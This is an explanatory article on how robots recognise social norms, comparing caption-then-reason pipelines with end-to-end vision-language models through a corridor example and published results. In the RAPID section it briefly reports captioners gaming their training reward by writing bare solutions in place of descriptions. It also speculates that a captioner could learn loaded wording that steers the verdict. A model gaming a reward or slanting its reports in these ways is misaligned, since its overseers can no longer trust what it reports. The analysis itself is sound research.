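# Norm recognition in robots: captioning then reasoning, or one multimodal model

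## The task and the two designs

Norm recognition is the task of working out from a scene which social expectations apply and whether an action would meet or break them. A robot that works among people has to respect rules that nobody has individually programmed into it. A delivery robot, for example, should not cut into a queue or push through a conversation, and it has to rely mostly on its camera to avoid doing so. Engineers have two main ways to build norm recognition. In the first, a vision model writes a description of the scene, and a language model makes the judgment from that description without access to the image. In the second, a single multimodal model receives the image and the question together and makes the judgment.

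Both designs build on language models and vision-language models (VLMs). A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, follow instructions and argue from premises. Its input and output are both text. A VLM also produces text, but it takes images as well as text as input. It can list the objects in a photograph, describe what people are doing or answer a question about them.

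### Norms and what defeats them

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden in a given situation. They need not be written down, and they include both the ban on theft and how near to stand to someone during a conversation. Because norms vary between cultures, a robot that tries to recognize them is always trying to recognize some community's rules, even when its builders have not said whose.

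Many norms are defeasible, meaning that the verdict changes with context. The standard example is the title of a paper by Han, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* Philosophers and logicians also call an argument defeasible when it gives good grounds for its conclusion but further information could overturn it. *Defeasible Reasoning*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits the philosopher John Pollock with distinguishing two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion as it usually would.

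This is a problem for any system that works from a summary of a scene, because omitting a true premise can lead defeasible reasoning to a wrong conclusion, whereas in deductive logic it can only leave fewer conclusions. For example, "He is reading a book" is a true description of the man at the wheel, but because it doesn't mention the wheel, it supports the verdict that all is well.

### Two people in a corridor

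The example used throughout is a delivery robot that drives down a corridor and meets two people standing a metre apart, with the only straight path running between them. If they are talking to each other, driving through would interrupt them, so the robot should wait, ask, or find another way. If each is looking at a phone and waiting for someone else, it can drive through. The walls, the gap and the number of people can be the same in both cases, but the people's gaze and stance differ.

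Human walkers do notice it. *Invisible walls* (Terwilliger, Di Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) tested nearly this scene on a university campus in San Diego. Two actors stood face to face, five feet (about 1.5 metres) apart, across the entrance to an outdoor hallway that students had to come back through. Of 51 students, 6 walked between the actors. When two chairs stood in the same places, all 22 students walked between them, and when the entrance was empty, all 26 walked through the same space.

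That result alone could reflect a wish to keep clear of people, whatever they are doing. The same team's larger street experiments show that the activity matters too. In one, with 1,861 walkers in the analysis, the actors faced each other and either made eye contact or looked down at their phones. Eye contact cut the odds of someone walking between them to about a third. Talking cut the odds to about half, but made no detectable difference when the actors were looking at each other, which is encouraging for a robot that has a camera but no useful microphone. Distance had a larger effect than either, with the odds at five feet about 6% of those at ten feet. In another experiment, the actors stood ten feet apart, and the odds of someone walking between them were about 3% as high when they stood face to face as when they stood back to back.

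These measurements show what people did on one American campus, but nobody asked the walkers what they thought was right, and the two can differ. Terwilliger and colleagues also found that the odds of cutting through were nearly three times as high when another pedestrian had done so in the previous five seconds. A robot that learned its norms from the crowd's behaviour would learn to cut through whenever someone else had just done so. People may also judge a robot more or less strictly than a fellow pedestrian, and experiments with human walkers cannot show which.

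### Seeing, knowing, deciding

A correct verdict in the corridor takes three steps. The robot's software has to detect that two people are close together and looking at each other. It has to know the norm against walking through a conversation. And where norms or duties conflict, it has to decide which takes priority. Suppose the robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre. The people are still talking and the norm still applies, but delivering the blood matters more. Philosophers since W. D. Ross in 1930 have called such a duty prima facie, meaning that it gives good grounds for thinking one ought to act on it, but those grounds can be defeated.

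Pollock's distinction shows where each step can fail. The phones are an undercutting defeater because they break the usual link between standing close together and having a conversation. A system that fails to see them will get the case wrong however well it reasons. The blood is a rebutting defeater, and a system can perceive everything in the corridor correctly but still give the blood the wrong weight.

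Studies that classify models' mistakes use similar categories. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a test built on first-person video, distinguishes errors of perception, errors about which actions are sensible, and errors about which norm takes priority. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) labels the failures of simulated robots in much the same way, but adds a label for plans that ignore a norm the model has already identified or been given.

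That further label belongs to a related problem. Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026), in *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, expect a norm-capable agent to identify norms, detect violations and then decide whether to comply. Norm recognition covers only the first two, ending with a verdict on whether an action violates a norm. A robot can recognise a norm and still break it if its planner gives the verdict too little weight or never obtains one.

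The three steps are a way of analysing the task, and no model has to carry them out in that order. They also depend on each other. The norm determines which facts are relevant, so a component that only perceives the scene still needs some way to pick out what will matter later. A person describing a corridor, for example, would not mention where two strangers are looking without a reason to think it important.

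### The designs as formulas

Let x be the image from the camera (or several frames of video), q the question and y the answer. In the corridor, q might be "May the robot drive between these two people?" Depending on the experiment, y can be a verdict such as "okay" or "wrong", or a choice from a list of possible actions.

In the pipeline, a captioner C turns the image into text, and a reasoner L answers from the question and that text:

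y = L(q, C(x))

In the end-to-end design, one VLM, written M, receives the image and the question:

y = M(x, q)

A caption here is any text that describes a scene, from one line to several hundred words, written by a machine or a person. The reasoner L never receives x. If C writes "two people stand in a corridor" both for the pair in conversation and for the pair with their phones, L receives the same input for both and cannot distinguish them.

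The letters stand for roles, and a model that accepts both images and text could act as C, L and M in turn. The captioner is usually a VLM itself, so the designs may differ only in whether the engineer asks that VLM for a description or a judgment. A system is a pipeline if the judging step has no access to the image.

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An end-to-end model that does this may start by describing the corridor, which makes it look like a pipeline that captions first. But the model still has the image while it judges, and can use details it never wrote down. Its stated reasons may therefore be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect what actually determined the answer. A pipeline guarantees only that whatever the reasoner used from the scene came through the caption. The reasoner's explanation of how it used the caption can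 still be unfaithful.

Engineers can also give the judging model both the image and a caption, y = M(x, q, C(x)). This arrangement is the combined input.

### Where the pipeline came from

This form of the pipeline goes back to *Socratic Models* (Zeng, Attarian and colleagues, 2022), from Google. The VLMs of the time had learned from images and their captions. Language models had learned from far more varied text, including novels, exam questions and computer code, and so had picked up commonsense knowledge that captions rarely contain. Zeng and colleagues therefore proposed combining the two by writing the vision model's output into the language model's prompt, which required no further training of either model.

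In their image-captioning system, for example, a vision model scored lists of ready-made phrases against the picture, covering kinds of place, kinds of object, the type of image and the number of people. A template put the best matches into a paragraph, and a language model, GPT-3, continued it with several candidate captions. The vision model then picked the caption that fitted the picture best. Information therefore went back and forth between the models, and y = L(q, C(x)) is the simplest case, in which it goes only one way. For video, the system captioned key moments and assembled them into a log of events, so that a question such as why the wearer of the camera had gone to the front porch could be treated as reading comprehension. In a simulation of a robot arm with blocks and bowls, an object detector listed what was on the table, a language model wrote the steps, and a separate control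 program carried them out.

Captioning then reasoning was a sensible trade-off in 2022, because fine-tuning the largest models was expensive, data for new robot tasks was scarce, and the language model was the strongest reasoner available. It still made sense for norms a year later, when Han and colleagues found that GPT-4 working from captions judged better than any VLM they tried. Zeng and colleagues also noted that the text passed between the models gives people, including non-experts, an "interpretable window" into the system, a benefit that does not depend on which model is stronger.

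They were equally open about the drawbacks of their system, which often failed to capture a person's facial expression or the spatial relations between objects. In the corridor, its template would have recorded a photo, two people and an indoor place, none of which indicates whether the two people are talking.

The original argument for captioning first depended on the best reasoning models being unable to take images, but leading general-purpose models now accept them directly. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, gave first-person views directly to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. An engineer who chooses a pipeline today needs a different reason, such as the readable text it produces between the two steps, or evidence that the particular VLM on the robot judges better from text than from images.

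### Three test conditions

Experimenters test what each design contributes by asking models the same questions while varying the input. The names for these input conditions differ between teams.

| Condition | What the judging model receives | Name in Rezaei and colleagues | Name in Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-only | q | Blind | LM |
| Caption-only | q and C(x) | Pipeline | Socratic Model |
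| Image | q and x | Video | VLM |

The question-only test is a control that measures how much a model can guess from the wording. If the question reads "May the robot interrupt the two colleagues?", a model can infer the answer from the verb. If most of the corridors in a test set contain conversations, a model that always answers "wait" will score well without any visual input. Zeng and colleagues noticed a similar problem in one of their tasks, writing captions for pictures in articles, where a language model given the article's text did about as well without any information from the picture as with it. Some test builders, including Rezaei and colleagues, remove the questions that models can answer without visual input. A low question-only score on such a test is partly the result of that filter, so it is weaker evidence of how guessable norms are in general.

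The gap between the caption-only and question-only scores measures how much the caption helped that reasoner. The gap between the image and caption-only scores is harder to interpret. If the same model judges in both conditions, the gap reflects the change of input, including the quality of the captioner. If different models judge, it also reflects the difference in their reasoning ability. Han and colleagues compared GPT-4 given captions with other models, such as LLaVA, given images. Their comparison could show which complete system was better in 2023, but not whether text or pixels are the better input for judging norms.

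Testing the same model on the same scenes in text and in images does not necessarily give a fair comparison of the two designs. Chowdhury and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5VL, thirty short stories about norms such as queueing and knocking before entering, and then the same stories as four-panel comic strips. The models did better on the text. But GPT-4o drew the strips from the text, so any detail lost in the conversion was missing from the pictures, whereas a robot's captioner loses detail when it turns images into text. The models also had to write out the story they saw in each strip before answering, which added a captioning step to the image condition. The study compared written stories with drawings of them, but a robot starts with camera images of real scenes.

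## Building each design, step by step

To build a pipeline, an engineer chooses a frame from the camera, tells the captioner what to describe, and passes the caption and the question to the reasoner. The engineer also decides what happens when the reasoner reaches no verdict, and how a verdict gets to the planner, the program that decides how the robot moves. An end-to-end model replaces the captioner and reasoner with one call, but it still needs a good frame and a planner that can use its verdict.

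### Choosing the picture

The simplest rule for choosing a picture is to use the latest one. *The World According to a Social Robot* (2026) describes an end-to-end system on the humanoid robot Pepper, whose front camera took a picture every four seconds. The software sent the latest picture and the person's words to the VLM Pixtral 12B. A four-second interval suits a robot that stands still and talks, but a delivery robot driving at one metre per second would cover four metres between pictures, which could be the whole distance to the two people in the corridor.

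A still picture also can't show anything that takes time, such as moving lips or a glance up from a phone. Rezaei and colleagues took one frame per second from each video and pasted the frames, in order, into a single grid. In their 2025 tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro got 45.3% of the items right from the grid, 32.3% from the video and 30.5% from the frames as separate images. Shuffling the frames in the grid cut the score to 31.9%, but shuffling the separate images raised that score to 35.4%, so how well the model followed the order of events can't alone explain the differences. The formats may rank differently on newer models, and comparing them on the model the robot will use takes little work.

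Sometimes no frame shows the decisive detail. Kwon, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning*, collected photographs of 70 cluttered desks, counters and tables for a robot to tidy. Annotators reported that 68% of the questions about individual objects could not be answered from the overall photograph. In such cases, a robot can move its camera and take another picture, as theirs did.

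### Telling the captioner what to look for

*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of instructing a captioner. The generic instruction asked for scenes, objects, relationships, positions and any text in the picture. The question-specific instruction added a line about what deserved special attention. The reasoner wrote that line from the text of the question alone, before it had any description of the image. For example, for a question about the smallest bar in a chart, the line asked for "the heights of all bars and their values". The prompt instructed the reasoner not to reveal the question or the answer options, so the captioner was asked only to report facts.

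The same method would suit the corridor. To answer "May the robot drive between these two people?", a reasoner that encodes the norm against interrupting can query where each person is looking, which way they are turned and what they are holding.

Qiao and colleagues tested the instructions on MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions that can't be answered without the image, with GPT-3.5 as the reasoner. Using GPT-4o's captions, GPT-3.5 answered 48.4% of the questions correctly under the generic instruction and 54.5% under the question-specific one. On questions about fine detail, accuracy rose from 41.6% to 51.6%. Weaker captioners mostly gained less, and one small version of LLaVA-NeXT went only from 39.3% to 40.3%. In one example, that model was asked to describe the length, texture and colour of a man's hair, but it described his shirt and his clapping hands. A small captioner on a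 robot could likewise fail to describe gaze when asked.

GPT-4o scored 61.0% on MMStar when it captioned the images and then reasoned from the captions, and 61.6% when it answered from the images directly. Going through text therefore barely lowered the strongest model's score in 2024. However, MMStar covers charts, objects, science and mathematics, and has no section on norms.

Qiao and colleagues also concluded that a small captioner could work well with a large reasoner, because caption quality seemed to depend little on the size of the captioner's own language model. In *Downscaling Intelligence*, Endo and Yeung-Levy (2025) found that this size did matter. They split the task in the same way and shrank the captioner and reasoner separately, using Qwen3 language models. Cutting the captioner's language model from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered scores by 15 percentage points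 on the kinds of task it had trained on and by 7 points on MMStar, often as large a drop as shrinking the reasoner caused. Extra training on ordinary captions recovered some of the loss but did not teach the captioner to pick out the details needed to answer a question, so Endo and Yeung-Levy trained it to do that directly.

### Letting the reasoner ask again

A reasoner may discover what is missing only after it has read the caption. Kwon and colleagues built a robot around this idea, with GPT-4 as the reasoner and InstructBLIP, a VLM of 2023, as the captioner. It worked as follows:

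1. The reasoner received a list of the objects on a surface.
2. It considered how one might properly tidy each object and then asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether a toy car was made of Lego.
3. It chose one of five camera angles, and a robot arm took a close-up from there.
4. The VLM answered the question from the close-up, with "Cannot answer from image" as a third option.
5. After several rounds of questions and photographs, the reasoner picked the most appropriate action from a list. A finished Lego model, for instance, should stay on display.

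On 308 objects, five rounds of this scored 27.7 percentage points higher than judging from the initial list. That figure averages two versions of the system, one with InstructBLIP and one in which people answered the reasoner's questions. Questions aimed at norms scored 5 points higher than plain factual ones, such as what colour a cup is, and close-ups scored 6 points higher than the overall photograph, but neither difference was statistically significant.

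In *Be My Eyes*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller benefit from conversation. They let GPT-4 question a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for up to five turns. On MMMU Pro, a test of college-level questions about images, the pair scored 49.9%, compared with 48.3% when the VLM could reply only once. The benefit was probably larger for Kwon and colleagues because they began with only a list of objects, which left almost everything to ask about, and each round could add a new photograph. Huang and colleagues began with a full description and never took another picture.

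Conversation can also introduce errors. In one of the larger groups of questions that Huang and colleagues analysed, GPT-4o answered correctly from the image but the pair did not, often because the small VLM had misperceived or miscommunicated something. To train the VLM, they generated up to eight practice conversations for each question and discarded the question if none reached the right answer, which typically happened because the visual information was too complex or abstract to put into words. If gaze and posture are hard to put into words, this filter would remove the cases a robot most needs to practise for norm recognition.

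### When the reasoner cannot tell

A reasoner given the description "two people in a hallway" should be able to decline to answer. Qiao and colleagues found that their reasoners often did so when a description held too few clues. They counted this as a failure of perception and substituted a random choice when comparing whole systems. Both are reasonable ways to score a test, but a robot should respond to a refusal by looking again, asking, or waiting.

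The prompt has to permit this. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) includes a prompt for answering from a description alone, which forbids the model to assume visual details that the description does not state. *SeeingEye* (2025) gives the reasoner two tools, one that ends the process with an answer and one that sends the captioner back with precise feedback about what is missing. This arrangement still needs a limit on the number of rounds and a default action for when the robot reaches it. In the corridor, the obvious default is to stop at a distance.

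### RAPID: training the captioner on the reasoner's answers

The captioner in Prism got no feedback on whether its captions helped. *Reasoning-Aligned Perception Decoupling for Scalable Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that feedback in RAPID, a system that follows Prism's two-stage structure.

In RAPID, the captioner, a VLM such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, writes two texts. One is a query-relevant caption, which the captioner writes with the question in mind but is instructed not to use to answer it. The other is a tentative response, the captioner's attempt at an answer. The reasoner, Qwen3-8B in the main experiments, receives the question and both texts. Its prompt includes a warning that the tentative response may be wrong, but also an instruction to repeat that response unless the reasoner has enough evidence against it.

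Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's standard captions led to more correct answers than its query-relevant captions, which it wrote after seeing the question. Qiao and colleagues had found the reverse. Gou and colleagues attribute the result to the model's extensive prior exposure to standard captions. After training, the query-relevant captions did better, with an average score of 53.2 against 51.1.

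The training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and an update makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Gou and colleagues first trained the tentative responses, rewarding those that were correct. They then trained the captions, using a method they named Visual Perception Optimization. For each image and question, the captioner writes four captions, and a separate language model, R1-Distilled-7B, answers the question from each caption in turn. Let o_i be a caption, y_i the answer it led to and y* the right answer, and let 1[...] equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The caption's reward is

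R_i = 1[y_i = y*] − λ · 1[y_i = y* and o_i contains no description]

with λ = 0.1. The update then depends on how the reward compares with those of the other captions for the same image:

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / sd(R)

Suppose two of the four captions lead to the right answer. The rewards are then 1, 1, 0 and 0, the values of A_i are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the captioner becomes more likely to write captions like the two that succeeded. If all four captions are proper descriptions and succeed, or if all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so the captioner learns nothing from that image.

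The λ term penalises captioners for writing a solution instead of a description, which they began to do during training. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the penalty of 0.1. If all four captions lead to the right answer and one of them is a bare solution, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.9, and A_i is about +0.58 for each description and −1.73 for the solution. Gou and colleagues also tried penalising any caption that contained part of the solution, which lowered the average to 51.1. A good description often includes the answer, as when the question asks for the time and the caption reports where a clock's hands point.

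The model that answers during training receives only the caption. When Gou and colleagues also gave it the tentative response, the final average fell to 49.5, lower than with no caption training. They explain that the model could rely on the tentative response instead of the caption, so the reward no longer measured the caption's quality.

Their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over seven tests of mathematics, science and logic, show what each part added:

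| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B answering from the image | 42.0 |
| Its caption and tentative response passed to Qwen3-8B | 47.5 |
| With trained tentative responses | 50.5 |
| With trained captions, no penalty | 52.2 |
| With trained captions and the penalty | 53.2 |

About half of the improvement came from attaching a better reasoner, before any training. The training cost roughly $250 in rented computing. Gou and colleagues also report that two end-to-end VLMs built around the same Qwen3-8B scored 58.6 and 60.3 after roughly a thousand times as much training computation. RAPID is therefore good evidence that an existing VLM can be improved cheaply, but weak evidence that captioning first is the better design.

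None of the seven tests concerns norms, and Gou and colleagues say that other domains would need specific adaptations. The reward would be a problem for norms because it needs a right answer, and Kwon and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other only 67% of the time about how to tidy an object. Also, if the only verdicts are "okay" and "wrong", a reasoner that guesses will be right half the time, so half of all useless captions will be rewarded.

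A subtler risk is that a captioner trained this way could learn loaded wording, such as writing "two people in a private conversation" whenever the likely verdict was "wait". The penalty would not apply, because the phrase is a description. The tentative response passes on the VLM's verdict explicitly. If the caption is "two people in a hallway" and the tentative response is "yes, drive through", the reasoner has no evidence against that response and is prompted to agree, so the VLM would have made the judgment even though the system is still a pipeline.

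### How an image enters an end-to-end model

An end-to-end model needs no caption, but it must still convert the image into a form that a language model can process. Endo and Yeung-Levy describe the usual design, which connects a vision encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector.

The encoder cuts the image into square patches and computes a vector, or list of numbers, for each. One widely used encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, has patches 14 pixels wide, so an image of 336 by 336 pixels gives 24 × 24 = 576 of them. The projector converts each vector to the format the language model uses for tokens, the words and pieces of words that it reads. The language model then receives one long sequence, with the image tokens z beside the text tokens t of the question:

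z_1, z_2, ..., z_576, t_1, t_2, ..., t_m

Inside the language model, a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on others. For token i, the model computes a score s_ij for how relevant each available token j is, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

It then updates token i with a sum of information from the other tokens, weighted by a_ij. This lets a token for "between" in the question take information from the patches that show the gap and the two faces. During training, the model learns which patches are useful for which words, typically first from captioned images and then from questions and answers about images.

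Qiao and colleagues list other constructions. Flamingo feeds visual features into extra attention layers inside the language model, and BLIP-2 puts a separate module between the encoder and the language model. Developers of proprietary models often do not publish such details.

In the design with a projector, the encoder processes the image without using the question, much as a captioner does under a generic instruction. But it passes on hundreds of vectors, and the language model uses the question to select among them. An end-to-end model therefore gets some of what Prism achieves with a question-specific instruction, without needing such an instruction, provided the encoder kept the relevant detail.

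Small details can disappear at this stage. Suppose the robot's camera has a 90-degree field of view and the two people are five metres away. The picture spans ten metres at that distance, so when it is shrunk to 336 pixels wide, a head 15 centimetres wide covers about five pixels, less than half the width of one patch. Cropping the full-resolution picture to the two metres around the pair before shrinking it makes each head about 25 pixels wide, or nearly two patches. Many VLMs do something similar by dividing large images into tiles. A captioner that is a VLM has the same limit, so a crop can help either design.

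When Endo and Yeung-Levy shrank the language model in end-to-end models from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters, performance at locating things in an image fell by 48%, while performance on tests that relied mainly on general knowledge fell far less. A robot that has to run a small model on board may therefore lose more of its perception than its knowledge of norms.

### Answering at once or reasoning first

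An end-to-end model can give its verdict immediately or write a chain of thought first. The two versions may differ by only a few lines of prompt. The direct-answer prompt in *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths* tells the model to look carefully, skip intermediate steps, and leave out any description of the image unless necessary.

Reasoning before giving a verdict lets the model weigh one norm against another, which it must do in the corridor when the robot is carrying blood. It takes longer and can also entrench a mistake. The model attends to its earlier words as it writes later ones, so if it begins with "two people are waiting in a corridor", that sentence can influence the verdict alongside the image tokens that contradict it. Rezaei and colleagues prompted every model that did not already reason by default to produce a chain of thought, so their scores don't measure how much the reasoning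 helped.

A builder can have a model write a description and then check it. *Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths* does this with its description-only prompt, which tests whether the model's text about an image is enough on its own to answer the question. If an end-to-end model outputs "wait" in the corridor but its description doesn't support that answer, either the description left something out or the model based its answer on something else.

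### Looking up similar cases

Either design can also receive examples of how people have judged similar scenes. Rezaei and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o in a method they named NormThinker. They stored half of the items in their EgoNormia test, each with its correct action and a description of the scene by Gemini 1.5 Flash. Software converted every description into a vector, a and b for any two scenes, and measured their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them:

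cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote a description of each new video. The software then found the five most similar stored scenes and added their correct actions to GPT-4o's prompt. GPT-4o judged from the video as usual.

On items outside the stored half, GPT-4o chose both the right action and the right justification 39.8% of the time alone, 41.3% with randomly chosen cases and 49.2% with similar ones, so similarity mattered on this measure. When only the action counts, as it might for a robot, GPT-4o scored 44.9% alone, 51.0% with random cases and 54.5% with similar ones. Most of that gain came from seeing correct actions from any cases, similar or not, perhaps because they showed the model what kind of answer scores well on the test. On the separate task of picking out every acceptable action, retrieval lowered the score from 59.6 to 56.2.

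The new questions were also closely related to the stored ones. EgoNormia averages 1.7 questions per video, and Rezaei and colleagues describe a split by question, so some new questions may have shared a video with a stored case. Their small test on videos from a robot avoids this problem. In that test, GPT-4o improved from 1 correct answer out of 11 to 5, and people got 8. Better models have come out since these 2025 results, and they may gain less from examples.

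NormThinker depends on a caption even though its judging model sees the video. If the caption for the corridor is "two people in a hallway", the closest stored scenes may be about passing strangers, and the advice in the prompt will be to keep to one side and walk on. Rezaei and colleagues did not build in strong protection against poor matches. A robot's software could discard cases below a minimum similarity, but that would not catch a case that closely matches a bad caption.

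### The corridor through both designs

We use the two versions of the corridor scene, one with a conversation and one with two people on their phones, and assume that every component works except where stated.

| What the judging model receives | Two people talking | Two people on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Poor caption | "Two people in a hallway" | "Two people in a hallway" |
| Good caption | "Two people stand a metre apart, facing each other. Each is looking at the other's face. One has a hand raised. The clear path runs between them." | "Two people stand a metre apart. Each is looking down at a phone. Neither is turned toward the other. The clear path runs between them." |
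| Image | Patches showing both faces and the gap | Patches showing both phones and the gap |

With the poor caption, a reasoner that can only answer yes or no will be wrong about one of the two scenes. If it can also answer "cannot tell", the robot stops in both scenes, which is polite but slow. If the reasoner can ask the captioner where the two people are looking, the reply makes the poor caption nearly as informative as the good one.

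The good caption describes gaze and posture without labeling them a conversation. From that description, the reasoner can infer that there is a conversation in one scene and none in the other, and return "wait" for the first and "drive through" for the second. *SeeingEye* similarly instructs its captioner to describe only visible content, in neutral terms. A caption that read "two people are talking" would lead to the same verdict when true, but if the captioner had guessed wrongly, nothing in the text would reveal the mistake.

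The end-to-end model receives the image in both cases, so its designers don't need to have thought of gaze in advance. It can still fail if the faces are too small, if it has learned that two people standing close together are usually talking, or if it detects the phones but gives them no weight. Any of these failures could produce the same wrong "wait", and an engineer could not tell from the verdict alone which had occurred.

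The blood is inside the robot, so the camera doesn't show it and no caption will mention it. In both designs, the engineer has to add it to the question, for instance as "The robot is carrying blood to an operating theatre. May it drive between these two people?" Other facts that can override a norm, such as a fire alarm or an instruction from a nurse, must also be added to the prompt if the picture doesn't contain them.

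### Handing the verdict to the planner

A planner can't compute with a word like "wait," so the robot needs a way to turn the VLM's output into something the planner can use. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey, notes that few earlier surveys had examined this link between a VLM's reasoning and a robot's motion. Developers have built the link in several ways.

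Kwon and colleagues' robot is the clearest example of a working pipeline. It had a set of hand-written skills, such as moving a named object, and software translated the reasoner's chosen action into a sequence of these skills. The robot was given each object's identity and location in advance. In a trial with 11 objects, the full system beat a version without close-ups by 18 percentage points and a version without follow-up questions by 13.5, differences of two objects or fewer. The trial shows that the parts can work together on a real robot, but it is too small to measure how much each one helps.

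*G2-Nav* (2026) describes a navigating robot on which one VLM makes the social judgment. Its developers criticise what they call "end-to-end" systems, in which the VLM also plans the movement. In their system, the VLM evaluates nearby people and the areas the robot could cross, and software turns the result into a costmap, a floor map that scores how strongly the robot should avoid each cell. A faster safety check runs separately, because the VLM's judgment may be out of date by the time the robot moves. The developers report safe and socially compliant navigation in real-world experiments.

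A costmap suits defeasible norms because a planner looks for the route with the lowest total cost. In the corridor, the cells between two people in conversation would have a high cost, and a detour or a pause would usually have a lower one. If the robot is carrying blood, the software can raise the cost of delay until driving between the two people becomes the lowest-cost option. Someone still has to set these costs, and so decide how much an interruption matters compared with a late delivery.

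In *LISN* (2025), which was tested on a simulation benchmark, a VLM reads the image and an instruction, then adjusts the settings of a fast controller. The controller is a social force model, which steers the robot as if people were pushing on it. If the VLM judges that two people are talking, it could strengthen the push away from the space between them. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) removes this handover. Its model learns from language-based reasoning in training, but on the robot it turns camera images into motion commands in real time, without a separate judgment that an engineer could check or overrule.

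## Measuring what a caption leaves out

Information theory shows that a pipeline's caption can never contain more information about the right verdict than the image it came from. Experiments show how much of that information real captions leave out.

### Why a caption can still help

The mutual information I(X; Y) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, measured in bits. Let X be the camera image, C(X) its caption, and Y the right verdict, and suppose the two people in the corridor are talking half the time and looking at their phones the other half. Before it looks, the robot has one bit of uncertainty about whether to wait. A clear image removes all of it, so I(X; Y) = 1. If the captioner always writes "two people in a hallway", the caption removes none, so I(C(X); Y) = 0. If it always reports correctly where the people are looking, the caption removes the whole bit.

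The data processing inequality is the general rule:

I(C(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

The limit holds for every captioner that works from the image alone. A captioner may have learned a great deal about how people behave in corridors, but that knowledge is part of the function C and adds no information about these two people. Only new evidence, such as the extra close-ups that Kwon and colleagues' robot took, can raise the limit.

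The inequality, which seems to favour the end-to-end design, assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an encrypted message. It contains as much information as the plain text, but someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. Decryption makes that information usable without adding any.

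They define usable information relative to a set V of predictors, which could be all the ways a particular model can turn an input into probabilities. Let f[x](y) be the probability that predictor f gives to the answer y after receiving x, and let ∅ stand for no input. Then

H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Suppose the VLM on the robot is right 70% of the time when it judges from the image, with 70% confidence in each verdict. It then uses about 0.12 of the one bit available. If it is right 90% of the time when it judges from a good caption, with 90% confidence, it uses about 0.53 bits. The caption contains no more information than the image, but this model extracts more from the caption. A language model that can't take images as input gets zero usable information from the image.

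Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disputes that description because processing makes existing information easier to use but doesn't create new information. The disagreement is about wording, since the inequality still holds for ordinary mutual information.

A caption can also do harm in a single scene. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the usable information in a single case can be negative, meaning the model would have done better without the input. If a caption wrongly puts phones in the two people's hands, and the model's probability for "wait" drops from 50% to 10%, the caption has contributed about −2.3 bits. Theory therefore can't settle which design is better for a given robot, so someone has to measure what its models get from images and from captions.

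### CaptionQA

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *CaptionQA*, a test they released in November 2025 with 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images. The images come from four domains: everyday photographs, documents, online shopping pages, and "embodied" scenes, which are frames from datasets such as first-person videos and robot recordings. The test works as follows:

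1. A VLM receives an image and the instruction "Describe this image in detail." It does not see the questions.
2. Qwen2.5-72B, used as a text-only reasoner, answers about fifty questions per image from the caption.
3. For comparison, the VLM answers the same questions directly from the image.

Human experts edited a list of 69 kinds of detail, and three OpenAI models used it to write the questions. To remove questions that a model could guess, Yang and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B only the question, ten times for each, and dropped those it got right more often than chance would explain. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered the remaining questions from the images, and people reviewed every question where either model's answer differed from the answer key.

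Most questions also offer the option "Cannot answer from the caption." A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and "cannot answer" scores 1/K + 0.05, where K is the number of ordinary options. With K = 4, that is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, slightly more than the average score for blind guessing. If a set of captions produces 70 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 20 "cannot answer" responses on 100 such questions, the score is 70 + 0 + 6 = 76. A caption therefore loses fewer points for omitting a detail than for getting it wrong, which suits a robot that can stop and look again.

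The rule also inflates the scores of nearly useless captions. Mistral Small's captions of embodied scenes scored 33.8, although they led to the right answer only 6.3% of the time. The losses below are therefore the percentage points of plain accuracy lost when captions replaced images.

| Captioner, tested in 2025 | Loss on embodied scenes | Loss on shopping pages | "Cannot answer" on embodied scenes |
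|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.8 | 5.0 | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.8 | 5.0 | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.1 | 8.8 | 35.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 41.8 | 25.0 | 44.4% |

Every captioner lost more on embodied scenes than on shopping pages. Much of what matters on a shopping page, such as the brand, price and product description, is already text that a captioner can copy. Many of the embodied questions ask how objects are placed, which way they face, what they are made of and whether they are within reach. Each of these details needs its own description, which a captioner that hasn't seen the question is likely to leave out.

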